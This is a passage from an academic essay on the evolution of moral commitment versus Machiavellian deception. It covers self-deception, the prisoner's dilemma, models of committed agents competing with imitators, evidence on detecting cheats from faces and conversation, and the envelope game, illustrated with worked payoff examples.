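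Researchers would need to vary the audience to tell the two accounts apart. If self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, they should do more of it with listeners who are good at spotting lies, and little when they have nobody to convince. Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants became more confident when they expected an audience, which favours this account, although they may also have started rehearsing their case, which could have raised their confidence.

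Selection can favour a by-product that turns out to be useful, so the objection does not settle whether self-deception is advantageous today. But we cannot conclude that it is merely because self-deception is common, since it may come with abilities that people could not do without.

### The man who always finds an exception

Suppose the manager of a small office draws up the rota for weekend shifts. He believes in equal turns and sincerely thinks he is fair. But whenever his own turn comes, he finds a reason why he should be excused. One weekend his back hurts, the next he has relatives visiting, and after that he has worked late all week. He might accept any of these excuses from somebody else. By the end of the year, his colleagues have each worked five weekends and he has worked none.

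The manager does not act like a committed agent, because he has never given up a weekend he wanted for the sake of fairness. He also differs from Glaucon's unjust man and Hume's knave, who both know what they are doing. But an agent can be Machiavellian without knowing it, so we need to find out what would change the manager's conduct.

Suppose his back gets better soon after the firm starts publishing the rota. If he reliably stops finding exceptions whenever others can count them, his conduct depends on how it affects his reputation, and he is Machiavellian in practice, however sincere he is. If he keeps finding exceptions in full view while his colleagues grow to despise him, his conduct isn't helping his reputation. He is then biased in his own favour rather than committed or Machiavellian.

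Suppose instead that a friend shows him the tally in private. He may be ashamed and quietly take the next five weekends, although nobody else would have known. If so, he had some commitment to fairness all along, but his bias had kept it from affecting what he did. Batson thought his mirror worked this way, but a larger study later failed to find the effect. Or the manager may say the tally is misleading because it leaves out everything else he does for the office. If he can always explain the evidence away, his belief in fairness won't make him treat anyone more fairly.

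Kurzban might say that there is no fact about what the manager really wants, because the part of him that talks favours equal turns while another part keeps his weekends free. His colleagues don't need to settle that question, since they will learn more about how to deal with him by publishing the rota.

### Cynical and self-deceived hypocrites

A *cynical* hypocrite knows that he is only keeping up appearances, while a *self-deceived* one believes he is good. The argument that selection favours appearing moral is compatible with both kinds. Selection acts on how convincing an agent is and on what it has to give up, and either kind might do best. Where lies are easy to spot, selection may remove the cynics and leave the self-deceived. The fact that most people feel sincere when they talk about morality is therefore no evidence against the argument.

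People need different defences against cynical and self-deceived hypocrites. Close questioning may unsettle a cynic, but a self-deceived hypocrite sincerely gives the wrong answer, so only a record of what he has done will expose him. However, he may well vote for rules that would bind him, because he expects to keep them. Unlike a cynic, he doesn't already know the facts about his conduct, so showing them to him will sometimes improve it.

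The benefit of self-deception depends on how often liars give themselves away. In laboratory tests, people do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth, which suggests that liars show few detectable signs. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these tests usually involve trivial lies between strangers, with no opportunity for questions. Schwardmann and van der Weele trained some of their interviewers to spot signs of lying, to test whether real confidence would matter more to them. By chance, however, nearly all the contestants in those sessions received accurate hints, so the results could not separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

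Self-deception loses most of its advantage when an agent can lie without giving itself away. On the figures above, a conscious liar who is caught only one time in ten, no more often than a self-deceived person, expects to gain 7, while the self-deceived person still expects 4. The two do equally well if the liar is caught two times in ten. Pinker makes the same point more generally, saying that self-deception is adaptive only with an audience that is trying to detect deception. He adds that if a mind would do better to act more boldly, it can become readier to act without getting its facts wrong.

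The written experiments are only an approximate test, because readers can't see the writer's face or hear their voice for signs of deception. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that having to persuade others raised people's opinion of their own performance by 0.11 standard deviations in writing and 0.31 in person. We would expect this difference if people deceive themselves more when their manner could give them away. However, the two experiments also differed in many other ways, including the prizes and the kind of test.

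Such an agent could still gain a little from believing its own story. It would have only one version of events to remember, and others might forgive it more readily if they discovered the deception. But an agent with a good memory does not need the first advantage, and it can get much of the second by claiming to have been sincere, unless others can check. An agent that did not deceive itself would also keep an accurate view of its own conduct, and so judge better which exceptions it could get away with. Hume's knave is a more plausible product of selection among agents like this than among people who can give themselves away by blushing.

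## Models in which moral commitment competes with imitation

The economist Robert Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust, even though blushing is a handicap for a liar. People with a visible conscience attract partners, and they may end up richer than cheats even though they pass up profitable chances to cheat. But if looking honest attracts partners, selection also favours dishonest people who look honest. Economists and biologists have modelled this competition between committed agents and their imitators, and their results depend heavily on how hard it is to detect imitators or to imitate convincingly.

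### A visible conscience

Most of these models use the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects. In the version in *The cost and benefit of deception* (Physics Today, 2015), the police offer each suspect a deal for betraying the other. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other gets three years in prison. If both betray, each gets two years, and if neither does, each gets one. Each suspect serves less time by betraying, whatever the other does, but both serve less if they both keep quiet than if they both betray. In the general form of the game, players *cooperate* (here, keep quiet) or *defect* (betray).

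Suppose two partners who cooperate earn 4 each, two who defect earn 2 each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator earns 6 while the cooperator earns nothing. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a summary of Frank's argument on a teaching website, calls committed agents "cooperators" and describes them as people who are honest even when it puts them at a disadvantage. It calls Machiavellian agents "defectors" and describes them as people who cheat whenever they can get away with it.

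If everyone could tell cooperators from defectors at a glance, cooperators would pair up and earn 4, while defectors would have only each other, earn 2, and die out. If nobody could tell, and a share *h* of the population were cooperators, a cooperator would earn 4*h* on average and a defector 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), which equals 4*h* + 2. Defectors would always earn 2 more, so cooperators would die out.

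Frank was interested in the cases between these extremes, where people can detect a conscience with effort. Suppose that a cooperator can give up 1 unit of payoff to check potential partners and be sure of finding another cooperator. Checking then yields 3 and trusting a stranger yields 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators, so checking is better when *h* is below 75%. Below that level cooperators check and earn 3, defectors earn 2 from each other, and the share of cooperators grows. Above it cooperators stop checking, defectors exploit them, and the share falls. The population therefore stays close to 75% cooperators. At that point defectors earn 2 when cooperators check and 5 when they trust, so their average matches the cooperators' 3 if cooperators as a group trust about a third of the time.

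If checking costs *k*, the same reasoning gives a share of 1 − *k*/4.

| Cost of checking | Payoff from checking | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | none |

With these payoffs, cooperators are a majority when checking reduces their payoff by less than 2. Above 2, cooperators who check earn less than defectors earn from each other, and cooperators disappear.

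Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, because the success of a trait depends on how common it is. Cheats prosper while they are rare enough that nobody bothers to check for them. If they vanished, cooperators would have no reason to stay vigilant, and the next cheat would do very well. So Frank's argument doesn't support the idea that selection will leave only Machiavellian agents, or that it will eliminate them.

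The defector's prize does not appear in the formula for the share of cooperators, so if exploiting a cooperator yielded 7 instead of 6, cooperators would still make up 75% of the population, though they would trust strangers less often. A bigger prize could still matter by making a better disguise worthwhile. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank argued in 1988 that evolution will favor more investment in scrutiny when cheats do more damage, and a parallel argument predicts more investment in manipulation when cheating is more rewarding. A better disguise raises the cost of checking and so moves the population down the table. The example treats that cost as fixed, so it can't be used to predict where a race between scrutiny and manipulation would end.

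### Preferences that evolve

Frank's cooperators are honest because they have a conscience, and they benefit from it without aiming to. Economists study such cases with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, agents do whatever best satisfies their preferences, whether selfish, generous or spiteful. Their actions earn them a material payoff, such as food or money, and only that payoff determines which preferences spread. Someone who hates cheating may lose money each time she turns down a chance to cheat, but her preference can still spread if people treat her better because of it.

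The results depend on whether agents can see each other's preferences. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied agents who meet at random. They found that only efficient outcomes can survive when preferences are perfectly observable, while self-interested behaviour wins when preferences are completely hidden, as Wang and Wu (2023) explain in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. An *efficient* outcome gives the two players the highest possible total material payoff. In the example above, mutual cooperation is efficient because it produces 8, compared with 6 when one player exploits the other and 4 when both defect.

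Visible preferences can let cooperation spread in a population where everybody defects and earns 2. A few newcomers arrive who like cooperating with anyone who will cooperate in return but would rather defect than be exploited. Because their preferences are visible, the newcomers recognise each other, cooperate and earn 4 each. They defect against everyone else and earn 2, like the rest of the population, so they do better overall and spread. Arthur Robson described a similar process in 1990, which economists call the "secret handshake". Once the newcomers are the majority, a selfish agent gains nothing by joining them, because they see what it wants and defect.

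When preferences are hidden, agents cannot use a handshake to recognise each other's type. A selfish agent among cooperators earns 6 while they earn 4, and nobody can treat it differently. Wang and Wu cite a 1998 result by Güth and Hartmut Kliemt that conditional cooperators cannot survive in this situation, because they cannot adapt their behaviour to the partner they meet.

Dekel and his colleagues also considered preferences that other agents can see only some of the time. Only efficient outcomes can still survive when preferences are almost always visible, and only selfish ones when they are almost always hidden. But these models treat the visibility of preferences as fixed, and a mimic would try to change it. In 2011 Robson and Larry Samuelson objected that the signs people give of their feelings, such as a tightening of the lips, are themselves products of evolution. Mimicry is common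 among animals, and many people get ahead by misleading others about what they want, so a model that assumes signals are honest excludes Machiavellian agents.

### Deception as a costly skill

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, responded to this objection by letting the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Each agent has a set of preferences and a level of sophistication. The lowest level doesn't reduce an agent's fitness, but each higher level reduces it more, perhaps because a bigger brain needs more food or because learning to manipulate people takes time away from learning other skills. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other, while agents at the same level can't deceive each other.

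A successful deceiver in this model sees exactly what the victim wants and can make her believe anything about what he will do. She then does whatever suits her best given that belief. If she likes to cooperate with cooperators, he persuades her that he will cooperate, then defects. Without deception, each agent sees the other's preferences and does what it most wants given what the other does, an outcome game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*.

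Heller and Mohlin then looked for stable populations. Roughly, a population is stable if all the types in it earn the same and a small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences and sophistication, cannot earn more than the residents. They proved that any stable population plays efficiently in every match in nearly all games, the exceptions being games with ties between payoffs.

This result is surprising for a model that gives deceivers so much power. The proof begins with the most sophisticated agents in the population. If they defected against each other, newcomers at the same level could copy how they treat everyone else but cooperate among themselves. Nobody in the population is sophisticated enough to deceive the newcomers, so they would earn more than the agents they copy when matched with each other and the same in every other match. Newcomers could therefore invade the population,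 so it isn't stable. Heller and Mohlin use a more careful version of the argument for agents at lower levels.

Different types must also play efficiently with each other. Suppose each of two types cooperates with its own kind, but one exploits the other when they meet. A pair then earns a total of 8 if both are the same type and only 6 if they aren't. If one type becomes slightly more common by chance, its members meet their own kind more often, which shifts the advantage towards them. They then become even more common, and the population moves away from where it started.

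So if a population playing the prisoner's dilemma is stable, everyone in it must be cooperating. Whether a stable population exists depends on two quantities. One is the *deviation gain*, the most a player can gain by acting differently while everyone else plays efficiently. In the running example it is 2, the difference between exploiting a cooperator and cooperating with one. The other is the *effective cost of deception*. If *k*ₙ is the cost of level *n* and *q*(*n*, 1) is the probability that an agent at that level deceives someone at the lowest level, the effective cost is

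*c* = the smallest value of *k*ₙ/*q*(*n*, 1) over all levels from 2 upwards.

Here *c* is the least payoff a player must give up for sophistication per successful deception, across all levels of sophistication. Cooperation is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is at most *c*.

Suppose that level 2 costs 0.6 and deceives one partner in five, level 3 costs 1.5 and deceives three in five, and level 4 costs 2.7 and deceives nine in ten. The ratios of cost to probability of deception are 3, 2.5 and 3, so the effective cost is the lowest of these, 2.5. A level 3 agent entering a population of cooperators gains 2 in three matches out of five, or 1.2 on average. That is less than its cost of 1.5, so cooperation survives. If level 3 cost only 0.9, the ratio would be 1.5 and the agent would have a net gain of 0.3.

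Premise 5 of the argument for the Machiavellian agent is that the agent gains more from selective morality than it loses through concealment, error and detection. Heller and Mohlin's condition is a precise form of one version of this premise. Where the premise fails, nobody in the stable population has any skill at deception. Everyone cooperates, so such skill would be only a burden, and selection removes it. The residents pass up a real gain each time they meet someone they could exploit, which looks much more like commitment than calculation.

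Where the premise holds, no population is stable in the prisoner's dilemma, including one of skilled Machiavellian deceivers. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would instead cycle endlessly. Nearly everyone would be naive and cooperative for a time, then agents of various levels would coexist and play inefficiently, and eventually the naive cooperators would return.

An earlier working paper with the same title (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) seems less favorable to cooperation. It assumed that a more sophisticated agent always deceives a less sophisticated one, and that the cost of an extra level could be close to zero. Only efficient outcomes could be stable there too, but a stable population also had to be playing a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't one, so that game had no stable population. The published formula explains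 the difference. If deception always works, *q* is 1 and the effective cost is the cost of one extra level. When that cost is tiny, even a small gain from cheating exceeds it. Cooperation becomes stable in the published version because attempts at deception can fail, and an agent bears the cost of its sophistication whether they succeed or not.

The results depend more on what agents can observe when nobody is deceiving them. In one variant of the 2015 model, agents at the same level could not observe each other's preferences, and inefficient outcomes could be stable. In the 2019 version, Heller and Mohlin also considered agents who sometimes fail to observe their partner's preferences in matches without deception. However rare these failures are, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, even if deception carries a very large fitness penalty, because each failure hides an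 agent's preferences without that penalty.

This is a serious limitation, because people do not observe each other's motives perfectly and are poor even at telling when a stranger is lying. The theorem implies only that costly deception would not by itself destroy cooperation among agents who were otherwise transparent, and no real population is like that. But the test of stability is demanding, so cooperation that fails it might still be common most of the time, as it would be in the cycles that Heller and Mohlin conjecture.

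### Why efficient does not mean moral

A cartel can be efficient in the sense these models use. Heller and Mohlin mention price competition as a game that their theorem covers, in which a seller can punish a rival by setting a price of zero. The efficient outcome for two sellers is the one with the highest combined profit, which they usually get by keeping prices high. A seller who would never undercut the other, even in secret, is a perfect cooperator in the model. Customers pay the higher prices, but they aren't players in the game, so their losses don't count against efficiency. The same is true of the victims of two thieves who divide their takings fairly.

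The preferences that sustain efficient play need not be admirable either. To prove that cooperation can be stable, Heller and Mohlin describe a population whose members prefer to punish anyone who doesn't cooperate. They are indifferent between cooperating and punishing when a partner does cooperate. They don't mind cheating an honest partner, but they don't prefer it to cooperating, which is enough for the proof. A committed agent in the sense used here would care about the partner, or at least about the rule.

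Wang and Wu's own model raises more doubts about which preferences would win. They let agents choose their partners, and call an outcome stable if no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. When everyone can see everyone's preferences, purely selfish agents can lose out because they may be unable to cooperate even with each other. Agents who care only about the total payoff can lose out because they are willing to stay with a partner who takes most of it. If a partnership produces 8 and the partner takes 7, such an agent has no wish to leave, because no other partnership would produce more.

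Two kinds of preference avoid both problems. *Morally constrained selfish* agents first want to produce the highest total with their partner and, among the ways of doing that, prefer the one that gives them the largest share. Such an agent would leave the partner who takes 7 and find another of her own kind, with whom she can divide the 8 equally. *Parochial efficient* agents try to produce the highest total with their own type and get no satisfaction from dealing with other types. They end up paired with each other, cooperate well, and on average earn at least as much as any rival.

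When preferences are hidden, morally constrained agents can lose their advantage. One with a bad partner may stay because she can't be sure who will accept her offer, and a stranger of another type might treat her worse. This risk does not deter parochial agents, who place no value on a partnership with another type and so lose nothing they value by trying again. In Wang and Wu's model, agents carry visible labels, such as a style of dress, and know what mixture of types each label stands for. In any stable outcome, agents pair with others who have the same label, and play is efficient under every label that parochial agents might carry. A selfish agent would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so it cannot go on sharing a label with parochial agents.

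Of the two kinds of agent that succeed in Wang and Wu's model, hidden preferences can defeat only the kind that deals fairly with partners of any type. The other kind, parochial agents, treats its own members generously and gives no weight to anyone else, which most people would not call morality. Wang and Wu also do not model how agents find suitable partners. Their stable outcomes are those that would remain after every dissatisfied pair had found each other without effort or delay. A Machiavellian agent does most of its damage before that point, while others still believe its label.

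### Cheats that persist

Heller and Mohlin's stable cooperators live without deceivers, but in many other models honest and deceptive agents coexist. Their own paper contains an example based on rock-paper-scissors, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose level 2 players, who have learned to deceive, always win 1 point from level 1 players, who have not, and players at the same level average zero against each other. Having the skill also lowers a level 2 player's payoff by 1 point per match. If a tenth of the population is at level 1, a level 2 player gains 1 point in a tenth of its matches and loses 1 point in every match for having the skill, so it averages −0.9. A level 1 player loses 1 point in nine matches out of ten, so it also averages −0.9. This mixture is stable if being at level 3 lowers a player's payoff enough. Everyone would average zero if nobody had learned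 to deceive, but no individual can do better by giving up the skill.

*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) examines how deception fares in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three fixed strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they give up some of their payoff to hide it, for example by waiting until nobody is looking or by lying about what they did. The honest defector resembles Glaucon's bungler, and the tactical deceiver resembles his perfectly unjust man.

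Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 1.5, and that cooperators mistakenly help open defectors one time in five. If concealment works 80% of the time, deceivers get help in 84% of their meetings with cooperators, since a cooperator may also help by mistake after seeing through the disguise. A rare deceiver then receives 1.26 a round, minus whatever payoff it loses by deceiving, while a cooperator earns 1. If that loss is less than 0.26, deceivers take over completely. They then have nobody left to deceive, and open defectors replace them because they avoid the loss. If concealment works only half the time, deceivers never spread.

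Deceivers don't stay in the population for long in either case. McNally and Jackson found that deceivers could persist if deception works less well as it becomes more common, which is likely if cooperators learn to recognise its signs. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that a deceiver goes unrecognised equals the share of the population who are not deceivers. With the same costs and benefits as before, and a cost of deception of 0.2, their equations give a stable mixture of about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. At a cost of 0.4, deceivers fall to about 9%. The outcome is much like that of Frank's model, except that his cheats stay rare because cooperators start checking when there are too many of them, rather than because cooperators get better at detecting them.

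McNally and Jackson also tested a prediction of their model on 24 primate species. If cooperation creates opportunities for deceivers, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. They gave each species a score from 0 to 3 for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young, and compared the scores with the number of reports of deception. Species with higher scores had significantly more reports, even after they allowed for neocortex size, how closely related the species were and how much scientists had studied each one. But the reports are mostly anecdotes, and an observer watching animals cooperate may be more likely to notice when one cheats. McNally and Jackson regard the comparison as only initial support.

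In *Costly hide and seek pays*, the physicists Szolnoki and Perc (2014) built on this model and found that raising the fee for deception can help deceivers. In their version, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who exploits a cooperator gets 1 + *r*, and the cooperator loses *r*. Cooperators recognise an open defector with probability *p*, without paying a fee, and then refuse to cooperate with it. Hidden defectors pay a fee, γ, in every encounter, and cooperators never recognise them.

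Suppose that *r* is 0.3 and cooperators recognise every open defector, so that open defectors earn nothing. The three strategies then do equally well only if cooperators and hidden defectors also earn nothing overall. A hidden defector gains 1.3 from each cooperator, so with a fee of 0.1 hidden defectors break even when one agent in 13 is a cooperator. Cooperators gain 1 from each other and lose 0.3 to each hidden defector, so they break even when there are ten hidden defectors for every three cooperators. The balance point is therefore about 8% cooperators, 26% hidden defectors and 67% open defectors. If the fee doubles to 0.2, hidden defectors need twice as many cooperators to cover it, and it takes twice as many hidden defectors to cancel out what those cooperators gain from each other. The share of hidden defectors rises to 51%, and that of open defectors falls to 33%.

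A population that mixes freely need not settle at this point. Szolnoki and Perc therefore ran simulations on grids of up to 36 million agents, who played with their four neighbours and tended to copy those who were doing better. As in rock-paper-scissors, each of the three strategies could displace one of the others. Cooperators spread among open defectors, whom they could recognise, hidden defectors spread among cooperators, and open defectors spread among hidden ones because they didn't pay the fee. With *r* at 0.3 and perfect recognition, a higher fee again meant more hidden defectors, until the open defectors died out. After that, a higher fee meant fewer hidden defectors, as one would expect, and above a fee of about 0.4 only cooperators survived. McNally and Jackson's stable mixture contains no open defectors either, which is why a higher cost of deception always reduces deception in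 their model.

Better recognition did not reliably help cooperators. With a fee of 0.2, raising *p* reduced the number of open defectors, but hidden defectors replaced them and the share of cooperators hardly changed. In a harsher version, with *r* at 0.7 and a fee of 0.6, cooperators took over the whole grid when their recognition was moderately good, but hidden defectors spread when it was better. Open defectors protect cooperators by driving out hidden defectors, and cooperators lose that protection when they are too good at spotting open defectors. In *Deceptive behavior may (deceivingly) promote cooperation* (2014), Perc told Phys.org that supporting one strategy may end up promoting another that preys on it.

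These results assume that a hidden defector who pays the fee is never recognised. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers can survive being caught some of the time, but they become rarer as cooperators learn to recognise them. Cooperators should gain from getting better at recognising every kind of cheat at once, but if they learn to recognise only the clumsy ones, they may help cheats who pass as moral to spread.

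## How hard it is to fake a moral character

The deceivers in the models of commitment and imitation give up a fixed part of their payoff to hide what they are. For people who fake a moral character, the disadvantages are less predictable. They have to keep track of who is watching, and they lose other people's trust when they get it wrong. According to premise 5 of the argument for the Machiavellian agent, the benefits of selective morality outweigh these disadvantages. Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard argued in 2012 that for most people they don't.

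### Why deserving a good name may be cheaper

Sperber and Baumard conclude that the easiest way to have a good reputation is usually to deserve it. A person who cares about treating others well can let the reputation follow. Someone who treats others well only when it will help her reputation has to work out on each occasion who can see her, who might hear about it later and what they would think. This takes constant attention, and one mistake can do great damage, because people who discover a selfish act may start to doubt the motives behind all the good ones.

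The idea goes back to a 1971 paper by Robert Trivers on reciprocal altruism, the exchange of favours over time. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) quotes a passage in which Trivers imagines someone who makes up for a misdeed purely out of self-interest. Trivers wrote that others should distrust him, because the "calculating spirit" that leads him to make amends now may lead him to cheat later, when he is unlikely to be detected or his victim is unlikely to survive. So a calculating person can lose trust without being caught in a selfish act, if others notice that she calculates.

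Sperber and Baumard accept that a few people may be skilled enough to benefit from cheating, and such people could persist as a minority, like the cheats in Frank's model. Their argument is about the typical person, and it depends on how the losses from cheating compare with the gains.

### How few mistakes a cheat can afford

Sperber and Baumard gave no formula. The one below, with its figures, is only an illustration of their point. Suppose that an agent gains *g* from a selfish act, and acts selfishly only when it thinks nobody will find out. With probability *e* it is wrong about this and loses reputation worth *L*. Working out whether the act is safe costs *k* in time and attention. Cheating then pays if

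*g* − *eL* − *k* > 0.

With *g* at 1, *L* at 50 and *k* at 0.2, the agent breaks even when *e* is 0.8/50, or 1.6%. On average, it gains 0.3 from each selfish act if it is wrong once in a hundred times, and loses 0.2 if it is wrong once in fifty.

| | *g* | *L* | *k* | Break-even *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| Larger gain | 5 | 50 | 0.2 | 9.6% |
| Smaller loss | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 8% |
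| Larger loss | 1 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.16% |
| Thinking is free | 1 | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Thinking is expensive | 1 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.2% |

Someone who is about to leave town has less reputation to lose, and can be wrong about one time in thirteen before cheating stops being worthwhile, while someone whose whole career depends on being trusted can make almost no mistakes. A larger gain also leaves more room for error, which is why Hume's knave saves his dishonesty for large gains. If thinking took no effort, the break-even error rate would rise only from 1.6% to 2%. Artificial agents may be able to calculate with less effort, but this does little for a cheat unless it also makes the cheat more accurate.

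The formula overstates cheats' gains in one respect, because it subtracts the effort of thinking only when they go ahead. A cheat has to examine many occasions to find the safe ones. If it is wrong 1% of the time, each selfish act is worth 0.5 before subtracting that effort. If the effort is 0.2 for each occasion examined, the cheat gains overall only when more than two occasions in five look safe. In a village where hardly anything stays private, a person who never checks whether cheating is safe will do better.

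On the other hand, a cheat can choose when to cheat. If it knows that the risk is 0.5% on one occasion and 5% on another, it can take the first opportunity and leave the second. Sperber and Baumard's argument is therefore strongest if people are bad at telling such risks apart. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% when it is really 3% expects to gain 0.3 but loses 0.7 on average. Nobody has measured how well people estimate their chances of exposure in everyday life in the range where a percentage point or two determines whether cheating is worthwhile.

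Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated a related problem, in which agents had to decide whether to cooperate without knowing if they would meet their partner again. The agents evolved to cooperate even when the signs suggested they would not, because mistaking a single meeting for the start of a partnership risked being exploited once, while the opposite mistake lost them all the benefits of a long partnership. For example, if an agent loses 1 point by helping and would gain 20 from a lasting partnership, helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a partnership is above 5%.

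Delton's agents are generous to strangers without any moral commitment, much like people who behave in anonymous experiments as if others will find out. This points to a gap in Sperber and Baumard's argument, because a habit of this kind might save as much calculation as real concern for others. The two lead to the same conduct until a temptation becomes very large, when someone who is honest out of habit has good reason to reconsider but someone who cares about the other person may still help. Real concern has an advantage over the habit only if other people can tell the difference at least some of the time.

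### Predicting what a stranger will do

In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other for money. Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. Before playing, the students predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two later ones by other researchers and three of their own, for a total of nearly 1,400 predictions by about 700 students. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicted cooperation from someone who cooperated, divided by the odds that she predicted it from someone who defected. A ratio of 1 means she was only guessing. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with plausible values from 1.34 to 3.57.

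The results varied a good deal between studies. The three that Sparks and colleagues ran themselves gave ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00, so the students in the first did no better than chance. Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly promised to defect, because everyone believed those players and including them would have made the predictions look better.

Even with a ratio of 2.19, players fail to detect most defectors. If they expect cooperation from 80% of cooperators, they also expect it from about 65% of defectors. If half of all strangers would defect, trusting only those who make a good impression would raise the share of cooperators among one's partners from 50% to 55%.

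That may be too little to protect cooperators. In the earlier example, a cooperator earns 4 with another cooperator and a defector earns 6 by exploiting one. Suppose that everyone's potential partners are cooperators who accept only people they expect to cooperate, and that anyone they reject earns nothing. Cooperators are accepted 80% of the time and average 3.2, while defectors are accepted 65% of the time and average 3.9. The two would earn the same only at an odds ratio of about 3.5. So if each pair met once and nobody heard what had happened, first impressions would not stop defectors from winning. First impressions would protect cooperators better if defectors also lost later partners.

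Predicting choices correctly in these experiments need not involve judging character either. A student who defects for a dollar or two may be honest in serious matters, and one who cooperates may be thinking of meeting the others on campus. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied the game show *Golden Balls*, whose contestants often played for very large sums. Contestants cooperated less when the stakes were higher. Opponents cooperated less with contestants who had lied earlier in the show, but only for one type of lie. Physical contact was associated with less cooperation, so it was not a reliable sign of good intentions.

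### What faces reveal

People learn much less from a photograph than from a conversation. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) ran two meta-analyses in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*. In the first, how trustworthy a face looked correlated at 0.14 with how trustworthy the person was, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The second found that people judging faces did better than chance, with an effect of 0.27. They were better at judging aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than at judging honesty or whether someone would return money. Foo and colleagues think accuracy this modest is unlikely to be useful in practice.

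Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, found no accuracy in these judgments when money depended on them. In their first study, 131 students in Zurich each played 31 rounds of a trust game. In every round they saw a different stranger's face and could either keep 10 francs or send them to that person. The researchers tripled any money sent, and the stranger had already decided how much of the 30 francs to give back.

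The students did use the faces to decide whether to send money. When Jaeger and colleagues altered a photograph to make the person look more trustworthy, the odds that a student sent money were 2.7 times as high as when they made the same person look less trustworthy. But students who saw unaltered photographs were no more likely to send money to people who returned more. They earned 257 francs on average, compared with 260 for someone deciding at random. They would have earned 310 by never sending anything, because the people pictured returned only about 7 francs on average. In a second study, 266 students earned more if they correctly predicted how much each person returned, but they could not predict this either, whether the photographs showed only the face or included the hair.

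Jaeger and colleagues used photographs of only 31 people with neutral expressions, so people might judge other faces more accurately. But their study avoids a weakness in the earlier evidence. Several of the experiments that had found some accuracy used the same set of photographs, and some used photographs chosen because people had judged them most accurately before. Mimicry is also a reason to expect faces to be poor evidence, since selfish people would gain the most from a face that attracts trust.

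Players who meet in person can ask questions, exchange promises and watch how the other person reacts. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions also seem to be less accurate when people don't know that a game is coming. When people do know, defectors have time to prepare an act, but they also have a plan to hide, and others know what to ask about. Someone chatting before an unexpected game has no intention to betray yet, so others can't detect one.

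Sparks and colleagues suggest that small groups may help too, because their one unsuccessful study had the largest groups, of three or four. In that study, even people who already knew each other predicted only 70% of choices correctly, while guessing would have been right about 75% of the time. In one of the older experiments, by Jeannette Brosig, players who already knew each other made no mistakes, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate.

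### The envelope game

People who can't see a person's motives can sometimes see how she decides. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. We are impressed if she agrees at once, but suspicious if she first asks how many pages it has, even if she then agrees. Hoffman and colleagues explain this reaction with a model they call the envelope game.

Two players are partners. At the start of each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope that states how much she could gain by defecting. She can open it or leave it sealed, and then she cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees whether she looked and what she did, and decides whether to continue or leave. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

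When player 1 cooperates, she gets *a* and player 2 gets *b*. When she defects, player 2 suffers a loss and she gets *c*₁ if the temptation is low, which happens with probability *p*, or *c*₂ if it is high. Both are more than *a*. Suppose *a* and *b are both 1 and *w* is 0.9. Player 1 can get 2 by defecting in nine rounds out of ten on average and 30 in the rest, and player 2 loses 20 whenever she defects. A lasting partnership is then worth *a*/(1 − *w*), or 10, to player 1 from the current round onwards.

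If player 2 doesn't mind her looking and leaves only after a defection, player 1 opens every envelope. She cooperates when she finds 2, because the partnership is worth more, and defects when she finds 30. Player 2 gains 1 in nine rounds out of ten and loses 20 in the tenth, an average loss of 1.1 a round. He would be better off without such a partner, even though she nearly always treats him well.

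Now suppose that player 2 leaves as soon as he sees her look. Once she has opened the envelope the partnership is over, so she might as well defect and take whatever she finds. That is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 on average, while leaving the envelope sealed and cooperating is worth 10. So she doesn't look. Player 2 gains 1 in every round and has good reason to stay. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone as long as

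*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × *c*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *c*₂.

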